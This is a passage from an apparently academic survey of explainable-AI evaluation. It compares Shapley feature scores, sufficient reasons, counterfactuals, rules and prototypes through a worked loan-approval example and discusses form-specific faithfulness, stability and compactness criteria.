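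An influential example also leaves out what the model learned from it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, analyze gaps of this kind using research on how people ordinarily explain behavior. They imagine a self-driving car that does 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera made it misread the sign. It then hits a hidden bump and crashes into a wall. People tend to look for four things in an account of such an event:

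- The causes of what the car's software represented: the sign, the camera and the debris.
- The representation itself: a limit of 50 km/h.
- External causes that had no effect on the representation: the bump.
- A contrast case: with a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

If an explanation omits one of these, people fill it in themselves and may get it wrong.

In one illustration, a model classifies a photograph of a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is an influential training image of a tiger. A reader may infer that the model relied on something the two animals share, such as belonging to the cat family. The same model then wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore, and the explanation is the same tiger image. Now the reader may treat the tiger as a contrasting case and ask what it has that the lion lacks, such as stripes. The explanation supports both readings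 because it doesn't show how the model represents the relationship between the images.

Jacovi and colleagues find a similar gap in feature attribution. If a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the explanation highlights "Mexican", the reader can't tell whether the model treated the word as a nationality, like "Indian", or as a kind of food, like "fish". These are thought experiments with an imagined reader, so they show which readings an explanation allows but don't measure how often people adopt them.

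The loan model has a simpler version of the same problem. The applicant can't tell from the income score of +5/24 whether steady income helps everyone or only people with another merit.

### Two lenders with the same reasons

Suppose a second lender ignores income and approves anyone with low debt or a clean record. This lender also refuses the applicant. High debt and a flawed record together are again the only sufficient reason, and either low debt or a clean record alone would again have led to approval. Only one row of explanations differs between the two lenders.

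| | Original lender | Lender that ignores income |
|---|---|---|
| Cases approved | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| Sufficient reason | high debt and flawed record | high debt and flawed record |
| Smallest counterfactuals | low debt; clean record | low debt; clean record |
| Scores, all eight cases as baseline | +5/24, −7/24, −7/24 | 0, −3/8, −3/8 |
| Scores, all three merits as baseline | 0, −1/2, −1/2 | 0, −1/2, −1/2 |

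The two lenders disagree about people who have unsteady income but low debt, a clean record or both. If the applicant pays off her debt and then loses her steady income, the original lender would refuse her and the other would approve her. The complete list of sufficient reasons and smallest counterfactuals is the same for both lenders, but the scores with all eight cases as baseline differ, with income getting +5/24 for the original lender and 0 for the other.

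But income is not part of any sufficient reason for either refusal, and some researchers consider any nonzero score for such a feature an error.

### The dispute over irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Exactly the same features appear in the smallest counterfactuals. By this definition, income is irrelevant to both lenders' refusal of the applicant. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that an irrelevant feature is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction", because once the values in a sufficient reason are fixed, the feature can take any value without affecting the output. They also appeal to Occam's razor, since a rule that includes an irrelevant feature is longer than necessary.

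Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who advocated Shapley scores, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, gives examples in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and a relevant feature scores 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with any number of features, and warns that people who rely on the scores may be misled about the causes of a prediction.

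The worked example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* is a decision tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the only sufficient reason for the output consists of features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 is irrelevant because it is in no sufficient reason, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at 0.1719, compared with −0.1198 for each of the other three.

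Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no models with four yes/no features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. When each input is counted separately, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score in about 75% of cases, outranked a relevant feature in about 10%, and had the largest score, as in the decision tree, in fewer than 0.2%. The mismatch in the loan model is thus very common, but the most striking reversals are rare, at least when every possible model counts equally.

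One can accept these calculations and still reject the conclusion by arguing that scores and sufficient reasons give different information, so a disagreement between them isn't evidence that either is wrong. In its definitions, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that identify a set of features that is enough to preserve or change an output from feature attribution, which measures how much each feature contributes. The survey doesn't treat this distinction as a full defense of Shapley-based methods, and it lists misleading scores under certain model structures among their known limitations.

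Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. The model's output may never depend on it, the output may not depend on it near a particular input, the model may predict equally well without it, or changing it may have no effect on the real-world outcome. They regard these as distinct scientific questions, not competing estimates of one quantity, and say that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods target the same kind of irrelevance. By that standard, counting how often Shapley scores disagree with sufficient reasons isn't a fair test of the scores.

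This is persuasive when applied to the two lenders. Changing only the applicant's income makes no difference to either lender's decision, but the original lender's decisions depend on income in other cases, while the other lender's never do. Marques-Silva and Huang use "irrelevant" for both situations, whereas the scores with all eight cases as baseline differ between them.

The guarantee that Štrumbelj and Kononenko described is also narrow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines it as covering a feature that doesn't change the prediction for any input, and income is such a feature only for the lender that ignores it. The guarantee holds only for the interventional version of the scores. Suppose half of all applicants have steady income. Three quarters of them have low debt, compared with a quarter of the other applicants, and half of each group have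 clean records. Because steady income is evidence of low debt, the conditional version then gives income a score of +1/12 for the lender that ignores it, so that score doesn't show that the model uses income.

Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate a further objection, based on the signs of the scores. Income's score is positive, so the applicant would hardly take it as a reason for her refusal, and the highest-scoring feature in their decision tree, feature 1, also has the opposite sign from the others. They answer that feature 1 plays no part in producing the output or in changing it. The second claim is doubtful. The applicant doesn't need to change her steady income, but low debt would get her a loan from the original lender only because she has it. With unsteady income, no single change would be enough. Feature 1 has the same role in the decision tree, where an output of 1 is possible only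 while it stays at 0.

The critics have a stronger case when a decisive feature scores 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features and a numerical output. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 3/2 when feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 when feature 2 is 0. For the input with both features at 1, feature 1 alone determines the output, and the output can't change unless feature 1 does. Yet with all four inputs as the baseline, feature 1 has a Shapley score of 0, while feature 2 scores 1/4. Feature 1 scores 0 because learning its value raises the average output by 1/4 if feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if feature 2 is known, and the two effects cancel.

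Few people who see a score of 0 would suspect that the feature had decided the outcome, and the explanation doesn't show the cancellation, though a defender can still say that 0 is the correct average. This example supports a narrower criticism than the critics make, namely that a Shapley score of 0 doesn't mean a feature had no influence, and nobody should present it that way.

Létoffé and colleagues define misleading scores as those that fail to match relevance, where a feature should score 0 if and only if it belongs to no sufficient reason. By that definition, income's score of +5/24 is misleading. Whether it misleads people depends on what they take the number to mean. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva add that the scores also fail to track adversarial examples, small changes to an input that alter the output. This is weak independent support,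 because the smallest such changes involve the same features as the smallest counterfactuals, and so the same notion of relevance. They also acknowledge the criticism that other definitions of Shapley scores exist. This criticism has some force, since in the loan model the mismatch over income disappears when the baseline is an applicant with all three merits.

Another defense of SHAP is based on its use in practice. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work by Zezhen Dawn He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its contributions to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigor, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. The reply is fair about popularity, but a tool that helps people make discoveries has more than popularity in its favor. In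 his July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva still described rigorous explanation with SHAP as a myth.

The critics want to keep feature scores. Létoffé and colleagues retain Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a simpler quantity, v(S), which is 1 if the values of the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, v(S) is 1 only when S contains both debt and record. The corrected scores, which measure each feature's share in guaranteeing the refusal, are therefore 0 for income and 1/2 each for debt and record.

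The correction takes a lot of computation. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of model, so no known efficient method works in every case, and computing any score that respects relevance is just as hard. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, therefore checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. They compared its rankings of features with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which fits the digits much better than the flowers. Low overlap is also to be expected if the two tools measure different things.

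For the loan model, the corrected scores are the ordinary Shapley scores with an ideal applicant as baseline, apart from the sign. The same is true of refusals by any model that never penalizes a merit. Under such a model, a set of the applicant's values guarantees refusal exactly when the model would refuse her even with every other feature at its best. Checking this is the same as giving the ideal applicant the values in the set and seeing whether the model refuses her. For these refusals, the correction therefore amounts to a change of baseline, which also changes the content of the scores. The corrected scores are 0, 1/2 and 1/2 under both lenders, so an applicant who expects to lose her steady income couldn't use them to choose between the two.

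## Which criteria apply to which form

Marques-Silva and Huang judged one form of explanation by another form's standard when they criticized Shapley scores for disagreeing with sufficient reasons. Such mismatches are easy to miss because most criteria for a good explanation sound as if they apply to any explanation.

Nauta and colleagues compiled twelve criteria from earlier literature and called them the Co-12 properties because each name starts with "Co". They grouped the properties by whether each mainly concerns an explanation's content, presentation or user. The last column of the table shows whether each property can be stated without assuming a particular form, a question they didn't raise.

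| Group | Property | Meaning | Free of any form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | yes |
| Content | Completeness | It covers as much of the model as possible | yes |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | yes |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | only for local explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" or "what if?" | yes |
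| Content | Covariate complexity | The features in it are easy to understand | only if it refers to features |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short | yes |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organization are clear | no |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes accurate probabilities | yes |
| User | Context | It meets the user's needs | yes |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with what people already believe | yes |
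| User | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it | yes |

Composition fails because it partly assesses form. Nauta and colleagues use it both for choosing between decision tables, trees and rules and for choosing colors, so it combines form with rendering. Completeness passes. They divide it into output-completeness (how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs) and reasoning-completeness (how much of the model's internal working it describes), though they treat the latter largely as a matter of choosing a suitable type of explanation.

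These properties are harder to measure without assuming a form of explanation. Nauta and colleagues list six tests of correctness that need no human participants, and the types of explanation each test mainly suits. Feature scores appear under all six, decision rules and prototypes under one each, and free text under none. Nauta and colleagues don't count counterfactuals as a separate type, but three of their measures are designed for them, which is another reason to treat counterfactuals as a separate form.

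Later work takes more account of form. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) groups measures from 362 publications into 41 families and classifies them along three dimensions, one of which is explanation type. It also compares 30 earlier reviews, of which five covered only feature attribution, two only counterfactuals and one only rules.

### From twelve properties to four

Subhash and colleagues reduced the twelve properties to four by keeping only what a formula can express:

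- Robustness: how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
- Faithfulness: how well it captures the way the model decides.
- Complexity: how much effort it takes to understand.
- Homogeneity: whether another property, such as faithfulness, is equally good for different groups of people.

Correctness and completeness fall mostly under faithfulness, and continuity falls under robustness. Homogeneity has no counterpart among the twelve criteria. Subhash and colleagues deliberately leave out plausibility, arguing that a faithful explanation of an implausible model has served its purpose.

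The criteria in the shorter list still depend on the form of the explanation. Subhash and colleagues need separate faithfulness formulas for surrogates, feature scores and examples, and they note that definitions of complexity also tend to be specific to the type of explanation. Homogeneity depends on form too, because it compares one of the other properties across groups.

### Faithfulness of surrogates

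Researchers can run a surrogate and the original model on the same inputs and see how often they disagree. The average loss is

(1/|X|) × Σ over x in X of L(f(x), E(x))

where f is the original model, E is the surrogate, X is a set of inputs and L is a penalty, such as 1 for a different decision and 0 for the same one.

Suppose someone summarizes the lender's model as "approve anyone with steady income". This surrogate gives the right decision in seven of the eight cases, so its loss is 1/8. It is wrong about case 4, the refused applicant with steady income, high debt and a flawed repayment record, and would lead her to expect a loan. The surrogate "approve anyone with steady income and low debt" also has a loss of 1/8, but its one error is case 3, so it would serve her better. The first surrogate also isn't homogeneous, because it is right for all four cases with unsteady income but only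 three of the four with steady income.

Agreement between a surrogate's outputs and those of the original model is usually called fidelity. Nauta and colleagues warn against treating it as correctness, since a surrogate can match every output by different steps. They say fidelity doesn't apply to readable models that make the decisions themselves, because there is no second model to compare.

### Faithfulness of feature scores

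The same test does not apply to the applicant's feature scores (+5/24 for income, −7/24 for debt and −7/24 for repayment record), because the scores alone do not predict a decision.

A deletion test makes the scores testable by adding what they lack. The researcher uses the scores to rank the features, chooses how many of the top ones to remove, chooses a baseline to replace them with, and runs the original model on the altered input. If the ranking is right, removing the top features should change the output a lot. Subhash and colleagues give two versions:

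- comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x without the top features)|
- insufficiency = |f(x) − f(x with only the top features)|

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the top features mattered, and low insufficiency is good because it means nothing important was left out.

In the loan model, removing a feature can mean averaging over its two possible values. The model's output for the applicant is 0, a refusal. Averaging out debt raises the expected output to 1/2, and averaging out the repayment record as well raises it to 3/4. Averaging out income alone leaves it at 0. With debt and record as the top two features, comprehensiveness is therefore 3/4. Insufficiency is 0, because high debt and a flawed record guarantee refusal whatever the income. A wrong ranking that put income and debt on top would have a comprehensiveness of 1/4 and an insufficiency of 1/2.

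Researchers often remove features one by one and average the changes in the output, which avoids choosing a cutoff. Removing debt, then record, then income gives outputs of 1/2, 3/4 and 3/8, an average change of 13/24. Removing income, then debt, then record gives 0, 1/4 and 3/8, an average change of 5/24. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of a random ranking, which here averages 9/24.

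All of these numbers depend on the baseline. If the researcher swaps in the features of an applicant who has no merits, the model refuses the altered applicant whichever features are replaced. Every ranking, including the wrong one, then gets a comprehensiveness of 0, so the test can't be used to distinguish them.

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a gray square in it. The square itself may then cause a large change in output. Some researchers train a new model on the altered data, but Nauta and colleagues object that this no longer tests the original model. Others fill the gap with realistic content, although the shape of the gap can still reveal what was removed.

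Views also differ on how closely scores should match the effects of deletion. One common measure requires only that the two correlate. Removing income, debt and record separately has effects of 0, −1/2 and −1/2 (original output minus new output). These correlate perfectly with the scores, though three features with one tie make a weak test. A stricter condition, called sensitivity-n, requires the scores of any n features to add up exactly to the effect of removing them together. The applicant's scores meet this condition for all three features together, since their sum and the effect of removal are both −3/8, but not for single features.

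No other scores could meet the criterion for both. To match the single deletions, the scores would have to be 0, −1/2 and −1/2, which add up to −1 instead of −3/8. This happens because debt and record interact in the model, and a list of separate scores cannot represent an interaction.

### Faithfulness of rules and counterfactuals

A rule is usually evaluated by its coverage (the share of all cases it applies to) and its precision (the share of those cases that get the stated output).

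| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Covers the applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt means refusal | 3/4 | 1/2 | yes |
| High debt and a flawed record mean refusal | 1 | 1/4 | yes |
| Unsteady income means refusal | 1 | 1/2 | no |

The first rule fails in case 3, where the applicant has high debt but gets the loan. Adding the flawed record to the rule's conditions removes the error but halves the coverage. The third rule looks best on both measures, but it does not explain this refusal because the refused applicant has a steady income.

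Precision also depends on who applies. The table treats all eight cases as equally common. If only one in twenty applicants with high debt were in case 3, the first rule's precision would rise to 95% without any change to the rule or the model.

A counterfactual has to pass a different test, validity, which means that the changed input gets a different output. Researchers usually report validity along with the distance from the original input, such as the number of features changed. For the refused applicant, "low debt" is valid at a distance of 1. "Low debt and a clean record" is also valid, but at a distance of 2, so it includes more change than she needs. "Unsteady income" is at a distance of 1 but is invalid.

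A method that can run the model on each candidate can discard the invalid ones, so it may reach 100% validity without finding good counterfactuals. Nauta and colleagues describe two further checks. Connectedness requires a continuous path from the counterfactual to a real training example, and pragmatism assigns a penalty to each change, which can be infinite for changes such as becoming younger. Both checks help to identify useful advice, but a counterfactual that fails either one can still be true of the model.

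### Faithfulness of examples

The direct test of an influential training example is to retrain the model without it. If D is the training data and z the example, its influence on the output for x is

f trained on D (x) − f trained on D without z (x)

Suppose the lender approves applicants if at least half of the past borrowers with the same three characteristics repaid their loans. Three past borrowers matched the refused applicant, and only one repaid. Removing either default would raise the share from 1/3 to 1/2 and she would get the loan, so each default was influential. If there had been four defaults and one repayment, removing one default would raise the share only from 1/5 to 1/4, so no single default would count as influential, although together they would be the reason for her refusal.

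Retraining the model is a flaw in a deletion test of feature scores, but it is the right way to test influence, because influence is a claim about training.

For prototypes, Subhash and colleagues give a measure of how badly a set of examples represents the model's behavior at x:

non-representativeness = (1/n) × Σ over i of L(f(x), f(xᵢ))

where x₁ to xₙ are the examples. It is 0 if the model treats all of them as it treats x.

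Non-representativeness doesn't detect a narrow selection, so it needs to be paired with a measure of diversity, such as the average number of features in which two prototypes differ. Cases 7 and 8 are both refusals, as are cases 4 and 5, so each pair has a non-representativeness of 0 for the refused applicant. But cases 7 and 8 differ only in repayment record, so a reader might conclude from them that the lender refuses only people with unsteady income and high debt. Cases 4 and 5 differ in all three features, which rules out that mistake.

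Cases 2 and 3 show most clearly how much the form matters. If the lender offers them as prototypes for the refused applicant, they get the worst possible non-representativeness score, 1, because the model approved both, but if it offers them as counterfactuals, both are valid at the smallest possible distance.

### Stability

Robustness, or stability, has a standard formula for local explanations:

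instability = the largest value of D(E(x), E(x′)) for inputs x′ close to x

Here E(x) is the explanation for x and D is a distance between explanations, chosen to suit their form. For feature scores, D can be a numerical difference or a change in ranking; for heatmaps, a measure of image similarity; and for rules, a check on whether the two rules match.

In the loan model, the smallest change to an input is switching one answer. The table compares the refused applicant with an otherwise identical person whose income is unsteady. The scores use all eight cases as the baseline.

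| | Steady income (case 4) | Unsteady income (case 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | refuse | refuse |
| Feature scores | +5/24, −7/24, −7/24 | −5/24, −1/12, −1/12 |
| Sufficient reasons | high debt and flawed record | high debt and flawed record; unsteady income |
| Smallest counterfactuals | low debt; clean record | steady income with low debt; steady income with clean record |

The decision is the same, but all three scores change, by a total of 5/6. Each counterfactual needs one more change. The rule about high debt and a flawed record can stay as it is, unless the method selects the shortest rule and switches to the one about unsteady income. Every explanation in the table is true, so the instability of the scores isn't an error. Unsteady income does count against an applicant on average.

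Subhash and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a model that changes quickly may have to change quickly too. A method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable but useless.

This kind of stability has no meaning for a global explanation. The lender's whole model fits into three rules: refuse if income is unsteady, refuse if debt is high and the record is flawed, and otherwise approve. This list is the same for every applicant, so its instability is 0 by definition. A more informative test would be to retrain the model on slightly different data and see whether the list changes.

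In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose four criteria for medical AI: consistency (their name for stability), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They demonstrate the framework on heatmaps for 150 synthetic mammograms. When they lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. This is a sensible test for heatmaps, though they had to rotate each heatmap back before comparing it. But they also call consistency the first step in evaluating "any explainability method", and a global rule list would pass that step automatically because it is the same for every image.

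### Compactness

Compactness looks like a simple matter of counting, but the things to count differ. For rules, researchers count the rules, the conditions in them or the longest set of conditions. For counterfactuals they count changes, and for prototypes they count examples. Feature scores have at least two measures of their own. Effective complexity is the smallest number of top features that keeps the output close to the original, which is two for the refused applicant. Entropy measures how evenly the importance is spread:

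entropy = −Σ over i of pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the size of feature i's score as a share of the total, ignoring signs. Her shares are 5/19, 7/19 and 7/19, so the entropy is 1.09, just below the maximum of 1.10 for three features. With an ideal applicant as the baseline, the scores are 0, −1/2 and −1/2 and the entropy falls to 0.69. The model and the applicant haven't changed, so the second set of scores is simpler only because it answers a simpler question.

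Three rules and three scores can differ in how much they cover and how hard they are to read. The three rules above contain three conditions in total and cover all eight cases. The three scores cover only one applicant, who needs to know the baseline to interpret them, and the lender would need 24 scores to cover all eight cases. But three rules with ten conditions each would be much harder to read than three scores.

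Subhash and colleagues define complexity as mental effort but acknowledge that the formulas measure size. Size is a poor substitute for effort when comparing different forms, but a reasonable one within a single form, where a rule with ten conditions almost certainly takes more work than a rule with two.

### Unlike numbers and impossible demands

Many papers report these measurements simply as "faithfulness", which invites people to rank forms by them. For the refused applicant, the ranking might look like this:

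| Explanation | "Faithfulness" | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: high debt and a flawed record mean refusal | 1 | precision |
| Counterfactual: low debt | 1 | validity |
| Surrogate: approve anyone with steady income | 7/8 | agreement over eight cases |
| Feature scores | 3/4 | comprehensiveness |

The feature scores come last in the table even though their result is the best possible, since no choice of features could change her expected output by more than 3/4. The surrogate ranks above them despite getting her own case wrong. The order of the table is meaningless, but it is informative to compare numbers of the same kind, such as the 3/4 for these feature scores and the 1/4 for the wrong ranking of features.

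Another mistake is to demand a property that a form can't have. For example, no separate scores could satisfy sensitivity-n for both one and three features in the loan model. Implementation invariance requires that two models with identical outputs have identical explanations, and Nauta and colleagues list it as a test of consistency, mainly for feature scores. It would also be wrong to require it of influential training examples, which can differ between two lenders that make the same eight decisions.

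Failing such a test is still informative about the form. If an auditor needs to know how debt and repayment record interact, the failure of separate scores on sensitivity-n is a reason to use another form, though not evidence that a method calculated its scores badly.

Results for one method are also weak evidence about the form of explanation it produces. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six feature attribution methods on four tasks. All six methods produce feature scores, but the median rank correlation between their explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

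### Tests against known answers

The best way to check an explanation method is to use a model whose correct explanation is already known, which Nauta and colleagues call a white box check. The loan model allows this because anyone can read all eight decisions. When a model is unreadable, researchers often create artificial data in which certain features determine the answer, but they then have to assume the model learned to use those features.

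Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid that assumption by measuring importance on the trained model itself. They start from computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. To find the importance of a part, they remove it and record the change in the model's output:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

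The training data already includes birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble those the model was trained on. One test used black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, another used time series made from their outlines, and a third used tables with three numerical features.

They compared the importance values from nine methods with these reference values. Their similarity measure, Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ), adds up the overlap between the two sets, where eⱼ is the method's value and gⱼ is the reference value. A perfect match gives 1.

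| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | |
| T-SHAP (two versions) | | 0.39 and 0.42 | |
| LORE | | | 0.78 |

No method did well everywhere, and the ranking depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on images but scored highest, at 0.93, on a second measure of how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant regions. The gradient method scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance.

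The way the reference values for tables were calculated helps explain the gradient method's near-perfect 0.98. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered one feature by a hundredth of its range and measured the change in output. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly, so the method and the reference measured almost the same thing. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, used a baseline of zero, so it measured contributions relative to zero rather than the effect of a small change.

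The loan model, for example, approves the ideal applicant (steady income, low debt, clean record). Removing her steady income changes the decision, but removing only her low debt or only her clean record doesn't, because either one makes up for the other. The reference values are therefore 1, 0 and 0. Her exact Shapley values, with an applicant who has no merits as the baseline, are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their similarity to the reference is only 2/3, though both calculations are correct. So the known answer for feature scores depends on how importance is defined.

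LORE explains decisions with rules and counterfactuals, and it came second of six methods on tabular data. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues first converted its output into feature scores, so its result of 0.78 applies to those scores and doesn't show that rules are more faithful. They say that others could extend the framework to more forms of explanation by choosing suitable measures, but it currently tests local feature scores on artificial data.

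### Criteria by form

The right measure depends on the form, so a system that offers several forms needs several sets of measures. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) lists the evaluations of MetaExplainer, a system for combining explanations, separately for each explanation type. The table below does the same for the forms discussed here. Free text has no row because a sentence can make any of these claims, and the right test depends on which one it makes.

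| Form | Faithfulness | Stability | Compactness | Unsuitable criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate or global rule list | agreement with the model's outputs | change after retraining on similar data | number of rules and conditions, or of nonzero weights | stability between similar inputs, if global |
| Feature scores | deletion tests with a stated baseline | change in scores or ranking between similar inputs | effective complexity or entropy | agreement of predictions |
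| Single rule | precision, together with coverage | whether similar inputs get the same rule | number of conditions | agreement on cases the rule doesn't cover |
| Counterfactual | validity | whether similar inputs need similar changes | number or size of changes | representativeness |
| Influential training example | retraining without the example | whether repeated training gives the same examples | number of examples | implementation invariance |
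| Prototypes | representativeness, together with diversity | whether similar inputs get the same prototypes | number of examples | validity as counterfactuals |

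## Comparing explanations that differ in form

A lender that gives each applicant one explanation has to choose between forms. It can't choose by comparing a rule's precision of 1 with the scores' comprehensiveness of 3/4, because those numbers measure different things. One alternative is to translate an explanation into another form and check what the translation preserves. Another is to measure both explanations on a scale defined without reference to any form.

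### Sufficient reasons and change sets

A set of features is a change set if changing all of them can alter the decision but changing only some of them can't. The refused applicant, who has steady income, high debt and a flawed repayment record, has two change sets, {debt} and {record}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that anyone who has all the change sets for a decision can work out all its sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

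The translation uses minimal hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does the same. According to the theorem, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the change sets, and vice versa.

For the refused applicant, a set must contain both features to hit both {debt} and {record}, so her only sufficient reason is {debt, record}. Conversely, either feature alone hits {debt, record}, which gives back the two change sets, {debt} and {record}.

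Case 8, the applicant with no merits, is a better test because it has two sufficient reasons, {income} and {debt, record}. Each minimal hitting set contains income and one of the other two features, so the change sets are {income, debt} and {income, record}. These are correct because the applicant needs steady income and either low debt or a clean record.

The theorem is simple to prove. If a set of fixed values misses one of the change sets, it doesn't guarantee the decision, because someone could make that change without touching the fixed values. If it includes at least one value from every change set, no one can alter the decision without altering a fixed value. Ignatiev and colleagues took the underlying result from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

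Both complete lists are consistent with the same 16 of the 256 possible loan models, so they differ in form but not in content. If an experimenter gave each list to a different group, a difference in the groups' performance couldn't come from the information in the lists.

A single counterfactual gives less information. "With low debt, the model would have approved" gives the applicant one change set, {debt}. She can infer that every sufficient reason for her refusal includes high debt, but not whether high debt was enough by itself. 64 models are consistent with the refusal and this counterfactual. Adding the counterfactual about a clean record reduces the number to 32, and adding that there are no other change sets reduces it to 16.

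The theorem is about features, not their values. That makes no difference for yes/no features, but if debt is an amount, the change set {debt} doesn't specify how far the debt has to fall. A list of every value that would work can be long. In an example from *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), one statement of the form "any other value here would change the result" replaces eight that each name specific new values.

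### What a counterfactual leaves unsaid

Even the complete lists can't distinguish the original lender from the one that ignores income, because they don't identify the unchanged values that a new decision would depend on. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, attach those values to each counterfactual and call them its support.

The support for low debt is empty for the lender that ignores income. For the original lender, the support is steady income, so the counterfactual becomes "with low debt, and as long as your income stays steady, the model approves you whatever your record". This is equivalent to a rule, and together with the refusal it leaves 32 models instead of 64.

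Supports can be long. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explained 3,755 predictions made by tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees, on 21 datasets. The median counterfactual changed one feature and relied on seven others staying the same. For neural networks trained on the same datasets, the median support was 17 features. These supports aren't necessarily the shortest possible, because checking the features in a different order can produce a different support. Still, an applicant who is told only about the one change may be unaware of many conditions it depends on.

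Giving everyone a complete list of counterfactuals isn't practical either. For the tree ensembles, the program reached a five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases when listing every counterfactual at the smallest possible distance. Where it finished, the median list had 19 entries and the longest had 17,697. Finding one counterfactual with its support took about two seconds on average.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar repair in plain language. In its example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that being two years older won't matter and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt, but neither assumption follows from the counterfactual.

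Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice also holds for larger savings, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also notes that housing makes no difference but a change of job might. With these additions, the counterfactual, like a rule, covers a range of cases.

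### Conversions that keep or lose content

The lender's decision tree converts without loss into four rules, one for each path. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues convert a textbook tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item in the same way.

The conversion is lossless only for the whole tree. In the lender's tree, the refused applicant's path has three conditions: steady income, high debt and a flawed record. Her sufficient reason has only the last two. Dropping income adds content because the rule then also applies to case 8, and her path alone can't justify that step. Checking the tree's other paths would show that income makes no difference when debt is high and the record is flawed.

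Converting counterfactuals into feature scores loses content. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) generate several counterfactuals for an input and score each feature by the share of them that change it. The refused applicant has two smallest counterfactuals, one changing her debt and one changing her record, so debt and record each score 1/2 and income scores 0.

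These scores can lose information that the counterfactuals contain. Suppose an applicant without steady income, low debt or a clean record approaches two other lenders. The first would approve her with steady income alone, or with low debt and a clean record. The second would approve her with low debt alone, or with steady income and a clean record. In both cases every feature appears in one of the two smallest counterfactuals and scores 1/2, so she can't learn from the scores which single improvement is enough, as she could from the counterfactuals.

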